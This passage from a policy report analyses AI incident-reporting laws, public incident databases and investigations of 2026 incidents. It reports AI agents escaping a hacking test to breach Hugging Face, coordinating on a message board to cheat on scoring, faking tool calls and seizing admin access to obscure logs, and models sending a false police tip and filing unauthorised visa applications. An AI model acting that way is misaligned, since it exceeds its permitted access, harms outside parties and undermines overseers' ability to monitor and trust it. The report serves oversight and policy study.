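China's strength is in emergency response. Its general framework has four phases, which are prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argue that frontier developers' safety policies fit into the first two. They recommend that Chinese regulators make such policies mandatory and require evaluations for catastrophic risk. Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report relatively large cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one. Those deadlines are far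 shorter than any in the EU or California, but they apply only when networks or data are damaged, so they would not cover a model that evaded its developer's controls without causing such damage.

Australia ran into the cross-border problem when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. California's law would not have helped, because reports under it go to California. A government that wants to hear about incidents on its own territory needs a named recipient for reports and a reporting duty, or at least an agreement, that covers foreign developers.

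### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while the company was testing their hacking skills, and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach is an obvious candidate for an incident report.

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute, the breach did not fit the first three kinds of critical safety incident because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth would have required the models to deceive OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

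In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the same breach, calling it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit does not contradict the state's reporting rule, because the two have different purposes. But the attorney general could investigate because OpenAI had made the breach public. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept quiet, SB 53 would not have brought the case to the state's attention.

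State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of controls. The breach might well have qualified as such an event. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

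In the EU, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, and there are two separate disputes.

Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure, rights infringement or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be.

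The second dispute is about whether the Act applied at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. This exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether it covers a model that breaks out of a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Such an escape happens in the real world, but it is awkward to call it a real-world test when nobody planned one. The Next Web adds that Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. If that argument succeeds, developers will have no duty to report on their newest models before release, when they know least about them.

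The AI Office has already acted, although lawyers have not settled this question. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. A working reporting system would already have provided the number of incidents.

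OpenAI's other incidents suggest how much the record depends on the company's judgement. It filed an EU incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. It filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it. An analyst counting formal reports would therefore include the wiki incident and miss RubyGems, without knowing which was worse.

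The next table applies the definitions to the breach and three other cases, the last two of which are invented. One answer is the Californian officials' view of the breach. The others are readings of the texts, which a court could interpret differently.

| Event | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | US key practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed | No, according to state officials | Control incident |
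| Anthropic's model files visa applications on a live government website | Doubtful, for lack of serious harm | Probably not | Control incident |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent wreck part of a power grid, and nobody is injured | Yes, if the disruption is serious and irreversible | Probably not, unless the damage is catastrophic | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent |
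| A released chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | Yes, if it runs on a model with systemic risk | Probably not | No, because the chatbot broke none of its operator's limits |

Each regime would miss some events that another would record, so a country could not count its AI incidents by adding up the reports from all three.

### When the clock starts

The statutory deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident, which can be long after it happens. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If California's deadline had applied, the company would probably have met it, even though the police had by then had the false tip on file for more than two months.

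A deadline that starts at discovery is fair, since companies can't report incidents they don't know about, but it puts no pressure on them to look. A developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, so it can file fewer reports without missing a deadline. A developer that improves its monitoring may find a year's worth of old incidents in a week, so officials should plot incidents by the date they happened, not the date they were reported.

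How fast a report needs to arrive also depends on what the recipient can do with it. Someone who can still contain an attack needs it within hours. For an annual national risk assessment, 15 days is soon enough, and a more complete report is worth the wait.

### Narrow and wide triggers

The most practical argument for a narrow trigger is the reporting burden. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer's agents carry out 100 million tasks a month and one task in 100,000 involves an uninstructed breach of some limit. The company would have to file 1,000 reports a month. At ten hours each, it would need about 60 full-time staff to write them, and the government would need people to read them. Most of the breaches would probably be minor, like those that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, and officials reading hundreds of them could easily overlook a serious one.

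Mandatory reporting rules also need legal certainty. The federal definition of a control incident depends on whether an action was "significant" and includes breaches of "implicit" policies. Those words do no harm in voluntary guidance, but if a fine of 3 per cent of global turnover depended on them, companies would either report everything to be safe or have lawyers contest every case. Death and bodily injury are much easier to establish than whether an action was "significant" or breached an "implicit" policy.

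The argument for a wider trigger is that a narrow one applies only after the harm has happened. Very few events will ever meet California's definition, and a government can't infer a trend from almost no reports. The breaches of summer 2026 hurt nobody, but they were the best available evidence that agents could escape from tests and attack real companies. The mandatory rules either didn't cover those breaches or left it in dispute whether they did.

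*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining incidents by the developer's own safety claims rather than by a list of harms. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", an argument, built from specific claims, that the system is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a company that had claimed its agents could not leave their test environment would have to report a single escape, even if it did no damage.

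Tying the duty to what the developer has promised is attractive, but a company that claims less will have less to report. The cases are also due only before public release, so a model in internal testing, like the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, might not have one. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the proposal, accepts that the definition has to avoid both missing threats and raising unnecessary alarms. It adds that a complicated definition is dangerous too, because an attacker can do more harm while staff work out whether an event counts.

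Much of the disagreement goes away if minor events don't each need a full report. A developer could report grave incidents at once and send a quarterly count of lesser control incidents and near misses, along with the number of tasks its agents performed. In the invented example, the company would send one count each quarter instead of 3,000 reports. California's larger developers already send summaries to the state on roughly that schedule. The counts would depend on how each company interpreted "significant", so officials could compare a company's counts with its own past counts more reliably than with its rivals' counts. GovAI, a research organisation, also wants reporting regimes to cover near misses.

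### What the duties leave out

A wider trigger would not help if the duty fell on the wrong party. The state laws bind developers, but the hospital, bank or school that uses an AI system is often the first to see the harm. The EU Act will give such deployers duties for high-risk systems once those rules apply. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. When somebody downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, there may be nobody who both knows of an incident and has to report it.

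The largest gap for a national assessment is ordinary harm. Voice-cloning fraud, a biased credit score or a chatbot's bad advice to one person will almost never qualify as a critical safety incident. Article 73 should eventually require reports of some of these cases, but only where the system counts as high-risk. Until then, a European government that wants to know about wrongful loan refusals has to rely on complaints, court cases and existing regulators.

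Mandatory reports have also contributed little to public knowledge so far. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the AI firms' own disclosures. California's annual summaries may add some information from 2027, but they will contain little if few events meet the threshold.

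None of these incident-reporting duties requires a developer to state how much people were using the system when it failed, so a government can't calculate a rate of harm from the reports alone.

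## How reports are obtained, investigated and learned from

Somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can report it, and in 2026 noticing sometimes took months. The table gives the known dates for five cases in which AI agents acted on other organisations' systems. At least four happened during tests.

| Case | Event | Developer detects it | Developer tells those affected | Public learns of it |
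|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 21 July | Unclear | OpenAI names its models on 21 July |
| Anthropic's model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications on a live State Department site | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | By 9 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unclear | Unclear | A month after detection | September |
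| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months late, after a newspaper asked |

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The model in the Philadelphia case filled in a police form about an unsolved murder, writing "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip arrived on 18 July and does not seem to have diverted police resources (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The company therefore took about ten weeks to notice the tip and at most about two more to report it, so a stricter reporting deadline would have saved only days.

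In Australia the delay came after the incident was detected. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited to finish its internal investigation before telling the government. The public was the last to learn that Gemini had got into the three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google disclosed this only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Late detection also lets a fault recur. Anthropic's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the company had caught the May application within a few weeks, it could have fixed the test before the model filed the rest. The company has since revised its evaluations.

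Those affected by an AI incident can't always report it themselves. A detective reading the false tip had no obvious way to tell that a model had written it. Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. But according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026), OpenAI did not name its own models as the attackers until ten days after the attack began.

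Consumers mostly report product problems to the seller. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of those who reported a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. Wei and Heim (2025) cite the poll in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and add that some model developers have no channel for reports of harm. If people report problems with chatbots as they do with other products, a government that relies on its own hotline will miss most complaints unless companies pass them on.

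### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems using seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options | What the nine industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; accountability for harm | One system rarely achieves both |
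| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Several channels find more than one |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Few systems handle both safety and rights |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard; situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world); near miss; harm | Near misses far outnumber serious harms |
| Enforcement | Mandatory; voluntary | Mandates mostly cover severe harm |
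| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Individuals need more protection than companies |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Reports need investigation and follow-up to improve safety |

A reporting system's goal shapes most of the other choices in its design. Engineers will stop describing their own mistakes to an agency that uses those descriptions to fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both to learn from mistakes and to penalize them may need two systems.

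Part of the evidence for using several reporting channels comes from aviation. One study estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the records of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent. Statisticians can divide the number of reported collisions by 0.91 to estimate how many took place.

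Near misses matter because severe harm is rare, so recording only severe cases leaves very little to learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm.

They chose only U.S. industries that already had robust reporting, and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. The nine cases are a good guide to building a reporting system, but they can't establish how much safer such a system would make AI.

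### Who should receive the reports

In the nine industries, regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file by law. That makes sense, because regulators can order recalls or impose fines. But regulators may prefer not to hear about incidents that make their supervision look poor, and companies have reason to tell them as little as possible.

The best-known alternative is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), through which pilots and other aviation staff voluntarily report problems. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and they have revealed hazards that appeared in no other source.

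NASA also runs a railway version, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, for the Federal Railroad Administration, but it did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. An independent administrator is evidently not enough to make a reporting system succeed. Wei and Heim credit the aviation system's success partly to the FAA's decision to involve industry early in the design.

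Incident reporting in AI could easily turn out as it did on the railways. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in AI companies. A general-purpose model can cause harm in a bank, a school or a hospital, so far more organisations would have to take part than in aviation.

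For AI, it would be sensible to send reports of severe harm to a regulator and candid accounts of near misses to a body that can't punish the reporter. But that body couldn't order a company to stop if it learned of a danger that was still unfolding. It would need permission to alert the regulator in an emergency, and reporters would need to know in advance when it could do so.

### Combining mandatory and voluntary reports

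Mandatory reporting can change behaviour as well as produce data. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws which found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Data-breach complaints fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

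Companies also exploit vague thresholds. When US rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the faults that investigators had identified. A mandate therefore works best with a clear threshold and a short first report that the company can amend as it learns more. Such a two-stage report would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting in Australia.

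Voluntary channels can collect what falls below the threshold, but they are a poor substitute for a mandate. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare. Writing for CSET, they propose three channels:

- **Mandatory:** organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
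- **Voluntary:** individuals and groups may report other incidents to an agency or professional body under clear guidelines.
- **Citizen:** members of the public, journalists and watchdogs can report through a form that is easy to find and use.

A single authority would set the minimum contents of a report, and each agency could add what its own sector needs. CSET also recommends automated collection of technical data and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

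If the CSET model had been in force when the false tip reached Philadelphia, its three channels would still have missed the incident until Anthropic found it. The mandatory channel would have produced a report only if the threshold covered harmless actions during testing. An Anthropic engineer could have used the voluntary channel, but not before late September. The police could have filed a citizen report in July only if they had known that a model wrote the tip.

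Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed that the US Congress establish a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, to receive reports of failures, accidents and security breaches. They argue that it would serve laboratories that discover a dangerous capability and whistleblowers who have nowhere to report. Pilots accepted NASA as the recipient of their reports because it did not regulate them, and NIST similarly sets standards but does not regulate AI companies. The October 2026 federal practices created a similar channel for control incidents, but with three receiving agencies instead of one.

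*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents. That is a manageable start, but it would leave out discrimination, bad advice and most other everyday harm.

A government that opens new channels should publish each one's figures separately, because the launch of a citizen hotline raises the reporting rate overnight.

### Candour and liability

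A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. Some firms also keep fewer records so that there is less for a court to demand.

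Anonymity helps employees more than companies. It can protect an engineer who fears dismissal, though people in other industries remained afraid even when nobody else could learn their names. It would do little to protect a frontier developer, because so few companies train frontier models that a decent description of the incident would identify the company. Anonymity also makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible.

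Under confidentiality, the receiving agency does not publish the reporter's name but knows it, so investigators can ask follow-up questions. Confidentiality doesn't necessarily keep a report out of court, however. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Physicians' actual behaviour may differ from their answers.

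A safe harbour is legal protection for those who report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. One objection is that a negligent developer could cause harm, file a report and escape the consequences, and so have less reason to be careful next time.

The strength of the objection depends on what the law protects. A law could prevent courts from using the report itself as evidence but still let victims prove negligence from logs and witnesses. It could reduce fines for faults that a developer reports promptly. Or it could bar victims from suing at all, which is much harder to defend because victims would lose compensation in exchange for the developer's candour.

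Whether a company reports an incident also depends on the penalty for concealment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finds an incident nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost $10 million in fines and claims. If the company says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that the incident will be discovered and cost it $30 million. A company that cares only about money would stay silent, because the expected cost of silence is $6 million.

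| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Company's choice | Expected cost of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $10m | 20% × $30m = $6m | Silence | $6m |
| Generous safe harbour | $5m | $6m | Report | $5m |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | $10m | 20% × $60m = $12m | Report | $10m |
| Modest safe harbour and heavier penalty | $7m | $12m | Report | $7m |

The generous safe harbour produces a report but makes incidents cheaper for the company, so the objection applies. The combination in the last row also produces a report, but makes each incident cost the company more than under the original rule. IAPS proposes a similar combination, with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and independent auditors to help detect it.

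The arrangement in the third row looks better still, since it produces a report and gives the company the strongest reason to take care. But it only works if the company has already found the incident, and if everything it finds is very costly, it has a reason to search less and keep fewer logs. Some protection for those who report is therefore worthwhile, along with a duty to preserve records and a penalty for hiding incidents. Nobody knows how much protection is right for AI, so a limited trial is wiser than a permanent exemption.

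### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

Reports usually describe what happened, and investigators try to establish why. The federal practices call for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to establish some of this for the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of what its investigators could and couldn't do.

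Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The extra data allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

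**Preserved logs.** The agents had tried to tamper with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks they probably didn't alter the messages in any important way. A developer could remove such doubts by continuously copying its logs to a place agents can't reach.

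Sometimes it is unclear whether logs exist. In a letter to Anthropic about the company's cybersecurity incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. The letter also asked whether staff had noticed unusual traffic, a question that members of Congress had raised in an earlier letter and that Anthropic's response had not addressed.

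**Attribution.** Investigators must establish which agent took an action, which model it ran on and who was operating it. METR searched the transcripts for the action that produced each of 100 randomly sampled messages. It concluded that its dataset covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Only someone with OpenAI's records could have established that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

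**Root cause.** The immediate causes are fairly clear. The agents were taking a hacking test in which an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and a shared software repository let them find one another. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

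None of this explains why the models were willing to attack another company. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) warns that it is hard to infer causes from an AI system's observable behaviour, and that updates to data or retraining can introduce faults at many points. To trace such causes, METR wants much deeper access, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. Here is how that compares with what METR had at OpenAI:

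| Access METR wants | Access METR had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had locked away the internal model |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the environment | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
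| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

Under the agreed scope, METR also did not assess whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The review period ended on 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date.

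**Independence.** OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that in some judgement calls it considered how to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. That worry is reasonable when access depends on developers' goodwill, which is a good argument for securing access some other way.

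The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found no sign that the agents had lied, but caught them making errors and describing the attackers' conduct too charitably.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access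 like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

The NTSB has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim say its insulation from politics makes companies more willing to cooperate. An AI equivalent would also need a legal right to evidence. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes giving a government agency the authority to obtain enough information to investigate an incident. With such a right, investigators could have obtained the internal model and the training data without OpenAI's permission.

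According to the Casar letter, OpenAI quarantined the internal model and held back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. These steps are substantial, but METR's inquiry was not set up to judge whether they would work, so someone outside the company needs to check them later.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require outside investigation of incidents or require developers to routinely share what they learn. It recommends seven changes to the EU and US state regimes, each of which faces a serious objection.

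| Recommendation | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Officials could drown in trivial reports |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Reports could expose trade secrets, and experiments often produce strange behaviour |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Few people have the skills, and deep access creates security risks |
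| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Tracing an agent could also expose its user, and people who run open-weight models can remove identifiers |
| Specify which data frontier developers must preserve | Storage is expensive, and logs may contain private conversations |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting | They could shield negligence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons across the industry | Details of a weakness could help attackers |

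The objection to covering tests and internal use is among the weakest. Most of the cases in the first table began in tests, so a rule that excluded tests would miss much of the best evidence about agents. Officials could exempt ordinary failed experiments by limiting the duty to report to behaviour that reaches an outside system or defeats a safeguard.

The privacy objection to preserving data is strong for public chatbots but much weaker for tests, which seldom involve customers' conversations. Governments could therefore begin with test logs. They should do so early, because companies can't recreate logs they have deleted.

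Independent investigation is harder to arrange. METR needed three experts, a great deal of computing power and a cooperative company to answer seven limited questions. A mandatory inquiry into every near miss would exhaust the supply of investigators. METR suggests that narrower initial inquiries could establish basic facts quickly, leaving full root-cause investigations for the most serious cases.

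Wei and Heim distinguish information about security vulnerabilities, which can be dangerous to spread, from information about safety hazards, which others need to learn from. Developers could tell one another that a shared software repository let isolated agents communicate, for example, without publishing the commands the agents used.

A government that expands its definition of a reportable incident to include near misses and internal tests should keep counting incidents under the old definition for at least a few years, so that it can tell whether a rise in reports comes from the wider definition or from growing danger.

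### What NIST's workshop found missing

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, before the summer's breaches. NIST asked in its slides, *AI Incident Response*, whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from those cybersecurity teams already handled.

NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. The report's areas for future work suggest that existing guidance is insufficient. NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents need updating for AI, and model developers may need new resources to prepare for incidents. Monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing about incidents also need more work. The 2026 cases exposed largely the same weaknesses, including the Philadelphia tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks and the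 tampered transcripts at OpenAI.

At the time of the workshop, NIST planned two sets of guidance, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction. Its examples of malfunction included false answers, failures in critical infrastructure and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. The October practices give little help to a company whose chatbot has harmed a customer.

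## Public incident databases and how well they reflect real harm

Governments still learn of most everyday AI harm from public databases of news reports, and headline figures from those databases can show opposite trends. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AIID's incidents rose 50 per cent year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The OECD says on AIM's website that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both figures depend on what journalists cover, and neither measures how much harm AI did. The count can rise while the share falls if coverage of AI failures grows more slowly than other AI coverage.

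### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

People find and write up the events in AIID. Atherton and McGregor set out the procedure for its editors, and one of their examples, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, shows how it works:

1. Somebody submits a source, such as a local newspaper's story, through a public form that asks for its address, author, date and full text.
2. An editor checks that the story describes a specific event, that AI was implicated and that the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users doesn't qualify, and neither does a wrong answer that nobody relied on.
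3. The editor searches the existing records by company, system, place and distinctive phrases. If the event is already there, the story joins it as another report. Otherwise the editor opens a new incident with its own number.
4. The editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved.
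5. Later sources join the same incident, such as a regulator's notice that it is investigating the blocked ambulance.

Classification comes last, and Sidhu and colleagues found no taxonomy that covered the full database.

AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. They added 148 incidents from May to July, compared with 109 from February to April and 108 from November to January.

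Incident counts depend on when and where editors look, so the jump from 109 to 148 doesn't mean that harm rose by a third. Editors add many incidents long after the event, and when they search for one kind of case they tend to find a cluster of them. They also go back for incidents reported outside the English-language press that they missed the first time. The oldest entries have a different bias because, according to the AI Incident Database's own history, its first compilers ran keyword searches on Google and opened the relevant links on the first three pages of results.

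### How an event enters the OECD's monitor

Software does nearly all the work in AIM. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps as they stood in September 2025:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
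3. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if its summary suggested an incident.
4. Another model reads three articles from highly ranked outlets and writes the title, summary, type of harm, severity and country.
5. The system finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

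AIM is far larger than AIID, but its exact size is unclear. The OECD says in one place that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around ten entries, and in another that AIM detects 30 a day. In September 2026, one page of results showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, the newest from 14 September, while another showed about 17,048, the newest from 16 September. The OECD has been reprocessing older entries with newer models, which might explain a falling total. An analyst who downloaded AIM twice could mistake such a revision for a real change in how often incidents occur.

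The OECD doesn't verify the articles, and its models sometimes label them incidents or hazards on weak grounds. One entry was based on an anonymous, unverified claim that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had replaced most of a software team. The model classified it as an incident because the text described actual job losses, even though its explanation flagged the claim as unverified. It also classified an article about the potential misuse of AI for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard, although nothing had happened, so counts that include such entries partly measure what people worry about.

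### Language models as classifiers

In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, AIID's human editors choose the incidents and a language model labels them under MIT's causal and domain taxonomies. Automated labelling makes it possible to label every incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIID held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports by October 2025, and that a tool of this kind had labelled all of them.

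Automatic labels apply the same rules to old and new entries, which makes trends easier to track, but they can't add facts that the news stories left out, and they need checking. Abraham and colleagues used AIID's category labels to select 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Only three were rated "substantial" in severity, and two of those were not autonomous vehicle crashes. One concerned the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and the other allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. None of the 75 received the top rating of "severe", although people had died in some of them. The researchers suspect that the severity rating, which was meant to capture effects on national security, reflects political and regulatory impact more than physical injury.

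### Known distortions

Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm caused by routine administration. AIM draws on news from around the world and ranks outlets within their own countries, which should reduce the bias towards English-language reporting, but it still can't include harm that no news outlet covered.

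A preference for dramatic events can even make a trend appear reversed. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then suspended its operations, and its collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Abraham and colleagues found that AIID's monthly incidents were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference was not statistically significant, but someone reading only AIID would have seen no sign that the danger had fallen.

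Duplicates are mainly a problem in AIM, which adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. If a chatbot contributes to a death in March, the family sues in June and a court rules a year later, AIM could hold three entries for one death. AIID's editors would attach all three stories to a single incident. Duplicates are one reason the number of AIM's 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm fell so sharply once researchers cleaned the data.

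Late entries make recent months look safer than they were. Among AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents, reports appeared on average 170 days after the event. Reports of deepfakes (AI-generated or altered media that imitate real people) appear much faster, and since 2021 half have appeared within about a day. Comparing the two harms over the last six months will therefore tend to understate the problem with autonomous vehicles.

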